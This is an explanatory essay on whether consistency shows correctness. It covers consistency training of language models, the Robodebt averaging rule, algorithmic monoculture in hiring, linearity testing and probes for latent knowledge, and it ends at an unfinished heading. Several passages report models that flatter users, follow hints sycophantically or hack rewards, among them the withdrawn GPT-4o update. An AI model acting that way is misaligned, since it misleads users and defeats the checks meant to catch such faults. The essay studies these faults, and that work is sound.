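Some training methods draw several answers, score them and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show a fault, this selection makes the fault more common than it is in a single random answer, and drawing more answers never reduces the effect. They also prove that selection makes the fault rarer if higher-scoring answers are less likely to show it.

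Suppose that half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. Of the high-scoring answers 60% are sycophantic, and of the low-scoring ones 20%. A single random answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. If the developer takes the best of three, at least one of them has a high score in seven cases out of eight, so the chance that the chosen answer is sycophantic is

7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%

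In the experiments, however, selection explained little of the results. In most cases, the share of faulty answers differed by less than 10 percentage points between high and low scores, so the score hardly predicted the fault. On one model with 8 billion parameters, training on a single answer with no selection reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several, and sometimes more. The source of the training answers mattered more. The reduction in reward hacking doubled when half of the answers came from an unaltered model of the same size, but almost disappeared when half came from a much larger model.

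Africa and Mani also ran a control in which the model trained on its single most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring, comparison or revision. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the actual methods, so fine-tuning a model on its own answers to a new set of prompts was probably enough to reduce these faults. The control in Chua and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, because that model became less sycophantic without training on any hints.

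Average sycophancy rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five methods that generate answers, but barely changed with the control (−0.7 points). Selecting or revising answers therefore seems to contribute to the increase, although only one method differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison. Using an outside model to score the answers did not prevent the increase, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 such runs.

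Africa and Mani suggest that the faults differ in how stable they are. The sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. Training that favours a model's steadiest behaviour would therefore preserve sycophancy and disrupt reward hacking. Khanbayov and Kurban's charts fit this account, since training on consensus there reinforced wrong majorities and reduced accuracy. But the account can't be used to predict which faults will be stable in a new model, and Africa and Mani recommend testing for faults again after consistency training.

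### Right hints and hints in new places

Tests of these methods normally use only wrong hints. But users are sometimes right, and a model that ignores a correct hint loses useful information. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions. Every method made both models follow wrong hints less often, though BCT had the weakest effect on Llama.

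The researchers then took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, and added a hint that named either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount. The drop for right hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints, depending on the method and model.

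Ignoring hints was a sensible policy on the training data because the hints contained almost no information. Only 239 of them, about 20%, named the right answer, which is roughly what random guessing achieves with four or five options. The policy becomes a problem when a later user is usually right. A developer who pairs clean and hinted prompts for training treats them as equivalent, which assumes that the user's opinion is no evidence about the answer.

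Better training targets did not solve the problem. In one version of BCT, Gupta and colleagues kept the model's clean answer if it was right, corrected it if it was wrong and the hint was right, and dropped all other questions. The model then followed more right hints than after ordinary BCT, but also more wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by other researchers, who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded models for correct answers. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right, but the method requires questions with known answers.

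The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared in the prompt. In training, the hint always came before the question. When it also came first in the test, each method removed at least 80% of the errors that wrong hints caused. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. RMCT on Llama depended least on position. BCT trained with hints in four positions also worked on hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama this training made it half as effective on hints at the front.

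A small group of attention heads carries the hint's influence to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt and found that this corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the hint's effect, but the same heads still carried it, which may be why a hint in a new position could still influence the answer.

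After RMCT training, Gemma partly adopted the trivial solution, answering D to 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that favours D whatever the user says will appear to resist every hint that names another letter. The researchers therefore counted more strictly, treating every wrong answer as a failure and leaving out questions whose right answer was the letter the model favoured. By that count, RMCT did no better than BCT on hints that came after the options.

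### What the model does without the hint

Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training reduced sycophancy, Africa and Mani found that it usually increased it, and Gupta and colleagues found that it suppressed good and bad hints alike. Much of the disagreement disappears once the answer to the clean prompt is taken into account, because that answer becomes the target. In the question about planets, where A is right, there are four possibilities:

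| Answer to the clean prompt | Hint | Target for the hinted prompt | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | B (wrong) | A | The model resists a wrong hint |
| A (right) | A (right) | A | Little changes |
| B (wrong) | A (right) | B | The model ignores a right hint |
| B (wrong) | B (wrong) | B | The model's error becomes more entrenched |

Irpan and colleagues studied mostly cases in the first row. Gemini answered about 90% of clean questions correctly and the hints were wrong, so its own answers were good training targets. The third row explains part of what Gupta and colleagues saw. Of the 239 training questions with a correct hint, Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the hint on 144 and Llama's on 114. On those questions, BCT trained the models to give a wrong answer to a user who had suggested the right one.

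Africa and Mani explain their own result in the same way, saying that their models were already sycophantic, so the target answers often were too. This explanation is less convincing for ACT and BCT, because Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gives no opinion for the model to agree with. A sycophantic style might still carry over. The damage to general ability is another possible cause, since a model that can no longer do the arithmetic has little to go on except the user's answer.

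Developers can check the clean answers before using them as training targets. In their work on harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model already refused in plain form, and they warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. The training itself needs no right answers, but to decide whether the targets are fit to copy, developers need a person or another model that can recognise a good answer. They also need one when they use whichever set of labels fits together best as the targets.

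Suppose, for example, that a benefit office trained a model on System 2's decisions. The model would refuse a claimant who earns 350 when the file arrived in the standard format, and consistency training would teach it to refuse that claimant in every other format too.

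## Consistent decisions under a wrong specification

Engineers use verification to check that a system does what its specification requires, and validation to check that the specification requires the right thing. In the 1980s the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased these as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" System 2, the benefit program with the wrong threshold, passes verification but would fail validation.

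Consistency tests mostly help with verification, which checks a program against its specification. Suppose a program always gives exactly the output its specification requires. If testers take their consistency rules from the specification, the program passes every test, however badly the specification fits its purpose. Testers can catch the fault only with a rule that correct outputs obey and the specified outputs break, and they have to know something about the purpose to write one.

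Checking decisions against each other may not reveal an error that the specification makes in every case. Suppose it adds 10% to every debt a benefit office collects. Two files with the same facts still produce the same debt, a larger overpayment produces a larger debt, and twice the overpayment produces twice the debt. Correct debts follow the same three rules, so the error shows only when someone compares a demand with the amount the person actually owes.

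### The Robodebt rule

Australia's government applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people between about July 2015 and November 2019. Its Robodebt scheme was meant to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. As Justice Beach (2026) described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly between the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who didn't supply enough information owed a debt. The department collected these debts by reducing later benefits and by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts.

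A person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't reveal. For example, a person might earn 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, when they receive benefits. In a simplified scheme, the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
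|---|---|---|
| Real income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on real income | not claimed | 600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | 200 |

The person correctly reported no income and correctly received 13 × 600 = 7,800 dollars. Based on the averaged figures, they were due only 13 × 200 = 2,600 dollars, so the program bills them for 5,200 dollars they don't owe.

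Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For people on benefits all year with uneven earnings, it can err in either direction. Under the same simplified rules, someone who alternates between earning 0 and 2,000 dollars is due 7,800 over the year, but averaging gives only 5,200. Someone who alternates between 0 and 400 is due 14,300, but averaging gives 15,600, so it could miss an overpayment. The errors are worst for people who claim benefits only while out of work, because averaging moves wages from the months when they had a job into the months when they didn't. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings over the tax year, because it doesn't coincide with the academic year.

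The rule was consistent. It gave the same debt to any two people with the same annual income and benefit record, and it would have passed any test that reformatted a file or ran it twice. But it wrongly treated people as equivalent when they had earned their money at different times. A tester who knew the law could have exposed this by checking that the debt rises when wages move from a fortnight at work to a fortnight on benefits, because averaging leaves the debt unchanged.

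### How the error came to light

The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures appear in the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and in Beach's judgment.

People outside the scheme recognised the error early. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and recalled in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that". A tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, and the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Beach noted that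 the government kept the scheme going anyway.

In November 2019 the government said it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and claimants began a class action the same month. The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for the debts. In 2020 it said it would refund the money, and in June 2021 the court approved a $112 million settlement. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, including legal costs. The government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts.

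A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then investigated for almost a year. In July 2023 it reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry's evidence also supported the claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the old settlement in September 2024.

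The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the new settlement at 548.5 million dollars: 475 million for compensation, 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million for administration. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. It also compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone in the class action, because many documented deaths are connected to Robodebt demands. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered, and the total cost to the government exceeded 2.4 billion dollars.

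Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would make validation easier. The report recommends that agencies document the assumptions behind savings measures of this kind and the data they rely on, and that they make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also recommends a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. Under Robodebt, the tribunal kept deciding individual cases correctly, but nobody with the power to change the rule acted on those decisions.

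### Training on a proxy

Developers specify a machine learning system's behaviour by choosing a training objective, a score that training is designed to raise, rather than by writing a rule for each decision. They often can't measure what they want, so they use a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with it. Training then favours any behaviour that raises the proxy, even if it doesn't serve the developers' purpose.

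*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured agreeableness because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thought the new reward had also weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in standard evaluations and a small user trial, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The launch checks did not test for sycophancy.

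Consistency checks might have caught part of this fault by comparing replies to users with opposite opinions, but they would not have caught excessive praise that the model gave to everyone.

Another common proxy is the score from a judge, a model that grades other models. These scores can rank a worse model above a better one. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, a model that is always right scores only 80%, while an exact copy of the judge scores 100%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models and underrated models more accurate than themselves. They recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against true answers.

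### When every employer uses the same system

A wrong specification can also spread across organisations. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same software, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they fall on the same people. Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture.

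This worry is realistic in hiring. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same vendor's hiring tools.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, explains why concentration matters morally. They start with one employer who selects staff by a pointless criterion, such as a fondness for puns. In their view this wrongs nobody, because an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. But if every employer uses the same criterion, some people can't find work at all. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and a criterion that doesn't even serve the employers can't justify it. Even a useful criterion may not justify it if the harm is great enough. Creel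 and Hellman therefore aim to make decisions less uniform instead of trying to find every arbitrary criterion. They add that an algorithm can satisfy the usual measures of fairness between groups and still reject the same individuals everywhere.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a system can also make decisions worse on average. In its model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use a vendor's, which is more accurate but identical for every customer.

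For example, let three candidates be worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor's does so 59.8% of the time. (Both follow the Mallows model, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and 0.46 for the vendor's.) The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

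| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks for itself | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the vendor | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better by using the vendor, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, each gets 1.236, compared with 1.241 if neither did. The firm that hires second then has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong, whereas a separate ranking would have given it a new estimate of who is best.

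The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears once the vendor's ranking puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful range of accuracy exists under fairly general conditions, but they don't prove that it is wide. A sufficiently better algorithm is worth sharing if average quality is the only concern.

Separate systems don't always solve the problem, because firms may train them on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why models might all reject the same qualified person. If training involves chance and different runs make different mistakes, retraining can help. But if the data contain nobody like that person, every run is likely to fail, because retraining on the same data adds no information. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants belong to an unusual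 group. A random sample of 100 qualified applicants misses the group entirely 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Reducing that risk to below 1% takes a sample of at least 459.

### How often language models fail together

The correlated errors described earlier are a reason to expect the same problem with language models. Switching to another company's model may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that on one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini.

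Correlations between pairs of models' errors do not determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In one case, four outcomes are equally likely: all three models are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. In another case, the four equally likely outcomes are that no model is wrong or that one of the three possible pairs is. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases, but all three models fail together 25% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

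Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the problems that every model got wrong, where no method of choosing among the models' answers can be right. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the joint failure rate was 12.7%.

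Differences in question difficulty can explain some of this agreement. If two models get every easy question right and every hard question wrong, they agree completely without either influencing the other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that allowing for the difficulty of each question greatly reduced the measured excess correlation and sometimes made it slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so questions that all the models get wrong because of a shared fault look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation vanished, and it returned as they added more varied models. Whether difficulty explains the agreement makes little difference to an applicant whom every employer's software rejects.

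Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring. Twenty firms used language models to rate CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the ratings had been random and independent, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate.

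In another simulation each firm could hire only one person, and the results were less one-sided. When all firms used the same model, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because they received several offers and could choose. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one also made someone only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Among the language-model arrangements, firms did worst when they all shared one model and best when they used the newest models from different companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

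### Randomising some decisions

Jain and colleagues propose deliberate randomness as a remedy. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that people can have claims of different strength to a scarce good. If two patients with survival chances of 51% and 49% need the same kidney, always giving it to the first almost entirely ignores the second's claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives both a chance. It also reflects the uncertainty in the survival estimates, since a difference of two percentage points may not be real.

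A full lottery can produce results that are hard to defend, such as giving a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore also consider a partial lottery. With 20 places, for example, the top 10 candidates get places outright, and the next 20 enter a weighted lottery for the other 10. In a simulation where employers selected a quarter of applicants, such a partial lottery lowered the selected applicants' expected quality by about 2%. When there were more than two employers, the share of applicants rejected by all of them fell by over 20%.

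This works only if each employer draws separately. If all employers shared a single random threshold, like the one that let the benefit office treat equal earners alike, they would all reject the same people. Separate draws help because they make decisions on identical applications inconsistent. Creel and Hellman suggest another method, which is to pick a model at random for each decision from several that perform about equally well. This does not help a person whom all those models reject.

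Randomising is also wrong where nothing is scarce. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how they compare with other defendants. The same reasoning applies to benefits that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. A claimant who earns 350 has a right to the money, and a chance of getting it is not enough.

### The case against scattered error

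Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that scattered errors, too, are unjust and expensive. They describe a 1970s study in which American judges given the same heroin dealer's case chose sentences ranging from one to ten years, so the punishment depended on which judge heard the case. Such errors also don't cancel out. If an insurer quotes one customer too high a price and another too low a price, it loses the first customer's business and loses money on the second customer's contract, even if its average price is right.

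Human inconsistency is also a poor substitute for a lottery. Jain and colleagues point out that prejudice often concentrates human errors on people from marginalised groups.

Uniform errors are also easier to reverse once they are found. Because all the Robodebt decisions at issue relied on the same rule, one court declaration could cover them. According to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634*, the court declared debts invalid, subject to certain circumstances, where they rested solely on averaging. Correcting erratic sentences would require reviewing each case. But an easily reversed error can still last a long time. Robodebt ran for almost three years after the public criticism of 2016, and refunds could not undo the debts' effects on people who had gone without food or died.

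Whether consistent or scattered errors are worse depends partly on how the harm adds up for one person. Five applicants who each lose one job offer can take another, but one applicant who loses all five may have no income, so scattering the errors reduces the harm. When each error withholds 100 dollars that someone is owed, spreading five errors across five people helps much less, and a single fault that officials can find and correct may be preferable. That advantage exists only if someone checks the rule and has the power to change it.

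### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas of use listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

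"Consistently" here refers mainly to steady performance over time. A system that was 95% accurate at launch and fell to 80% a year later could breach the requirement even if it treated identical files identically. The Article comes closer to covering consistency between equivalent inputs where it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also requires accuracy, so a provider can't comply just by showing that its system always gives the same answer.

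Providers must state their system's accuracy and how they measured it, but Article 15 doesn't define what counts as a correct answer. The provider of a model trained and tested on System 2's past decisions could report almost perfect accuracy even though the model refuses people who earn 350. Article 10 is more relevant to validation because it requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data measure and represent. For Robodebt, that would have meant stating the assumption that annual income divided by 26 represented a person's income in each fortnight.

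The Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its preamble says the definition of AI should exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and the averaging formula was probably such a rule.

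## When consistency is enough

Consistency is enough when every system that passes the consistency rules is acceptable. If unacceptable systems can also pass, people need other information to rule them out, and how much they need depends on how many systems pass. The rule that files A and B must get the same decision allows a great many systems, including System 2, which refuses everyone who earns 300 or more.

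### When the purpose is to treat cases alike

Sometimes only the relationship between outputs matters. Drivers in the same country need to keep to the same side of the road, but either side will do, so we can check that they all made the same choice without establishing which side is correct. Other requirements take this form once somebody has decided which details should not matter. If a clinic's software must hide diagnoses from receptionists, they must see the same screen for two patients who differ only in diagnosis. If hiring software must ignore sex, two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex must get the same decision.

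Passing a consistency test can mean little if the testers compare too few things. A fleet of self-driving cars that all drive on the right is consistent, but it will cause crashes in Britain because the cars also have to match other drivers. Hiring software may give the same decision when a tester changes the sex on an application, yet mark applicants down for career breaks, which more women than men take. A login page can't keep a password completely secret, because an outsider learns from each rejected guess that one password doesn't work.

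Even a thorough comparison won't expose a system that gives nobody anything, since it treats everyone alike:

| Requirement | A useless way to meet it |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses must not affect what receptionists see | Show a blank screen for every patient |
| Sex must not affect hiring decisions | Reject every applicant |
| All drivers must keep to the same side | Ban driving |

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) describes how Jackson, Mississippi, did something similar with its swimming pools. In 1962, the city had four pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After federal courts ruled against enforced segregation, the city council opened its parks and most other facilities to everyone, but it closed four of the pools and gave up its lease on the fifth. The YMCA, which owned that pool, kept running it for white people only. The council said it could not operate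 integrated pools safely and economically.

The Supreme Court upheld the closures by five votes to four. According to the Harvard law professor Randall Kennedy, cited in the Mississippi Free Press, the Court reasoned that closing the pools to everyone did not deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Comparing only how the city treated Black and white swimmers would have shown no difference, but residents still differed in where they could swim, because white residents had the YMCA's pool.

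The majority also held that the council members' motives could not by themselves make the closures unconstitutional. Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)*, notes that two later decisions undermined this view. Comparing outputs could not have shown the council's motive, since a city that closed its pools for lack of money would have treated swimmers the same way.

To rule out equal refusal, designers must specify what the system has to provide. One anchor may be enough. An anchor is a case whose right answer people know independently of the system, such as a claimant who earns 350 and whose entitlement a lawyer has confirmed. If file A is that claimant's and a program must treat files A and B alike, then it must pay on both, and System 2 fails this check.

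### How anchors settle a threshold

An anchor can settle more than one group of identical cases if consistency rules connect the groups. Suppose that incomes are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, that only income matters, and that the system must never refuse one person while paying someone who earns more. Without the last rule, there are 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible programs, because each of the 1,001 incomes could lead to payment or refusal. The rule leaves only 1,002, one for each possible threshold.

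Two anchors are then enough if they are well chosen. If the office knows that someone who earns 399 is entitled and someone who earns 400 is not, the threshold must be 400. But knowing only the answers for incomes of 100 and 900 would leave 800 possible thresholds, including System 2's.

This reasoning fails if the rules leave out something that matters. If the law also allows for children, testers who take anchors only from single people will never find out that the program ignores children. Robodebt's averaging rule would likewise have passed on any number of anchors with steady earnings, and testers would have needed one with uneven earnings to find the error.

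### The linearity test

Computer scientists have worked out precisely how much a consistency rule and a few anchors can establish for one class of functions. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) presents a test for programs that calculate mathematical functions. A program that passes the test can also be used to correct its own remaining errors, as *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains.

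In the simplest version, each input is a string of bits (0s and 1s) and each output is a single bit. Adding two strings means adding them position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. A function f is linear if, for all inputs x and y,

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

For example, let f add the first and third bits of a three-bit input. Then f(110) = 1 and f(011) = 1, which add up to 0. The sum of the two inputs is 101, and f(101) is also 0, as the rule requires.

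Linearity is a very restrictive rule. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, so the number of functions that give each input a one-bit output is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has more than 300 digits. Only 1,024 of these functions are linear, because every input is a sum of strings that contain a single 1, and a linear function's outputs on those ten strings determine all its other outputs.

The test picks x and y at random and checks whether the equation holds. Each check needs three outputs, because any two outputs for different non-zero inputs fit some linear function, however irregular f is. One successful check proves little, but a function that nearly always passes must be nearly linear. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) presents a proof that if f passes with probability at least 1 − ε, some linear function agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

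Dana Moshkovitz's lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare give a more elementary proof of a slightly weaker result. If f were linear, f(x) would equal f(y) + f(x + y) for every y, so each y's value of f(y) + f(x + y) can be counted as a vote for the right output at x. Let g(x) be the output with the most votes. If f fails the test on fewer than 2/9 of pairs, then for every x, more than two thirds of the votes are for g(x).

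It follows that g is exactly linear. For any x and y, each of these equations holds for more than two thirds of all inputs z, so at least one z satisfies all three:

g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z)

g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z)

g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z)

Adding the first two equations cancels f(z), because any bit added to itself gives 0. The result is the right-hand side of the third, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). The share of inputs on which f and g differ is at most twice the failure rate, because for each such input x, at least half the votes differ from f(x), and each of those votes is a failed test.

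By O'Donnell's bound, a function that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 0.7% chance of passing 500 random tests, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. For 10-bit inputs, it is more efficient to check all 1,024 inputs, because 500 tests need 1,500 outputs. But the number of tests needed doesn't grow with input length, so 500 tests give the same guarantee for 100-bit inputs, of which there are about 10³⁰.

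### Choosing among the linear functions

A function that always outputs 0 passes every linearity test, since 0 + 0 = 0. It is the equivalent of equal refusal. The other 1,023 linear functions also pass, so the test cannot show which linear function a program computes or whether it is the one people want. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes linearity testing as a first step, after which further tests can check whether the function is one of interest.

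Ten anchors determine a linear function on 10-bit inputs if they are independent, meaning no anchor's input is a sum of others. The ten strings with a single 1 are one such set. With only nine independent anchors, two linear functions fit them, and the two disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

If someone records one of the ten anchor answers incorrectly, the anchors determine a linear function that is wrong on half of all inputs. A few extra anchors will usually expose the mistake. Each one, chosen at random, has a 50% chance of contradicting the wrong function, so the chance that ten would all agree with it is 1 in 1,024.

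### Self-correction

Suppose now that a program f agrees with the right linear function on 99% of inputs, and that someone needs the right output for a particular input x, which may be one of those that f gets wrong. They can pick a random input r and calculate

f(x + r) − f(r)

(With single bits, subtraction gives the same result as addition.) If f is right on both x + r and r, the answer is right, because linearity makes the contributions of r cancel. Each of these two inputs is equally likely to be any string, so f has a 1% chance of being wrong on each, and the answer is right with probability at least 98%, whatever x is. Taking the majority of three answers, each with a new r, reduces the chance of error to at most about 0.1%.

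This works better than asking a language model the same question in several wordings, because the model may repeat a misconception every time. Here the random r sends each attempt to unrelated inputs, so the errors are spread out, as majority voting requires. The guarantee assumes that f is right on 99% of all possible inputs, counted equally. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies how to test linearity when 1s and 0s are not equally common.

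Self-correction moves every output towards the nearest linear function. If a program computes the wrong linear function on 99% of inputs and is right on some of the rest, the correction will usually replace those right outputs with wrong ones. The method is also useless when the right function isn't linear. A benefit program that correctly applies a threshold of 400 would fail the linearity test.

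### Looking for truth in a model's activations

Ordinary questions rarely have such strong mathematical connections. The most general rule is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses this rule to look for knowledge in a model's activations instead of its written answers, which can be false.

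The researchers turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves make less difference. They then train a probe, a small formula that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training tries to minimise

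[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything. It is 0.01 for a pair of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5. The formula can be computed without knowing the right answers.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. In one model, putting questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but left CCS about as accurate as before.

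The formula gives the same score if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so it can separate the answers into two groups but can't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better assignment. In practice, a user would need at least one anchor to choose between the two assignments, although Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose in principle, using statements joined by "and".

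Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the ambiguity is much greater than this. Any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, can give a perfect score. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms are zero for every question. For 100 questions, negation reduces the number of ways to label the 200 statements from 2²⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, and each anchor settles only one question.

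A simple probe can't produce all of those labellings, so the one it finds depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and in many runs CCS identified the added word perfectly. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice instead, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

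In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies, while still classifying other subjects well. Other methods that also worked without correct answers still classified most companies correctly. One of them, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which activations vary most and does not use the negation rule. In a separate comparison, it agreed with CCS more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the rule contributes little.

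Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency rules to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and a person's mistaken beliefs can also be consistent with each other. However, their experiments don't prove that the probes tracked Alice's beliefs, since the probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

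### Internal Coherence Maximization

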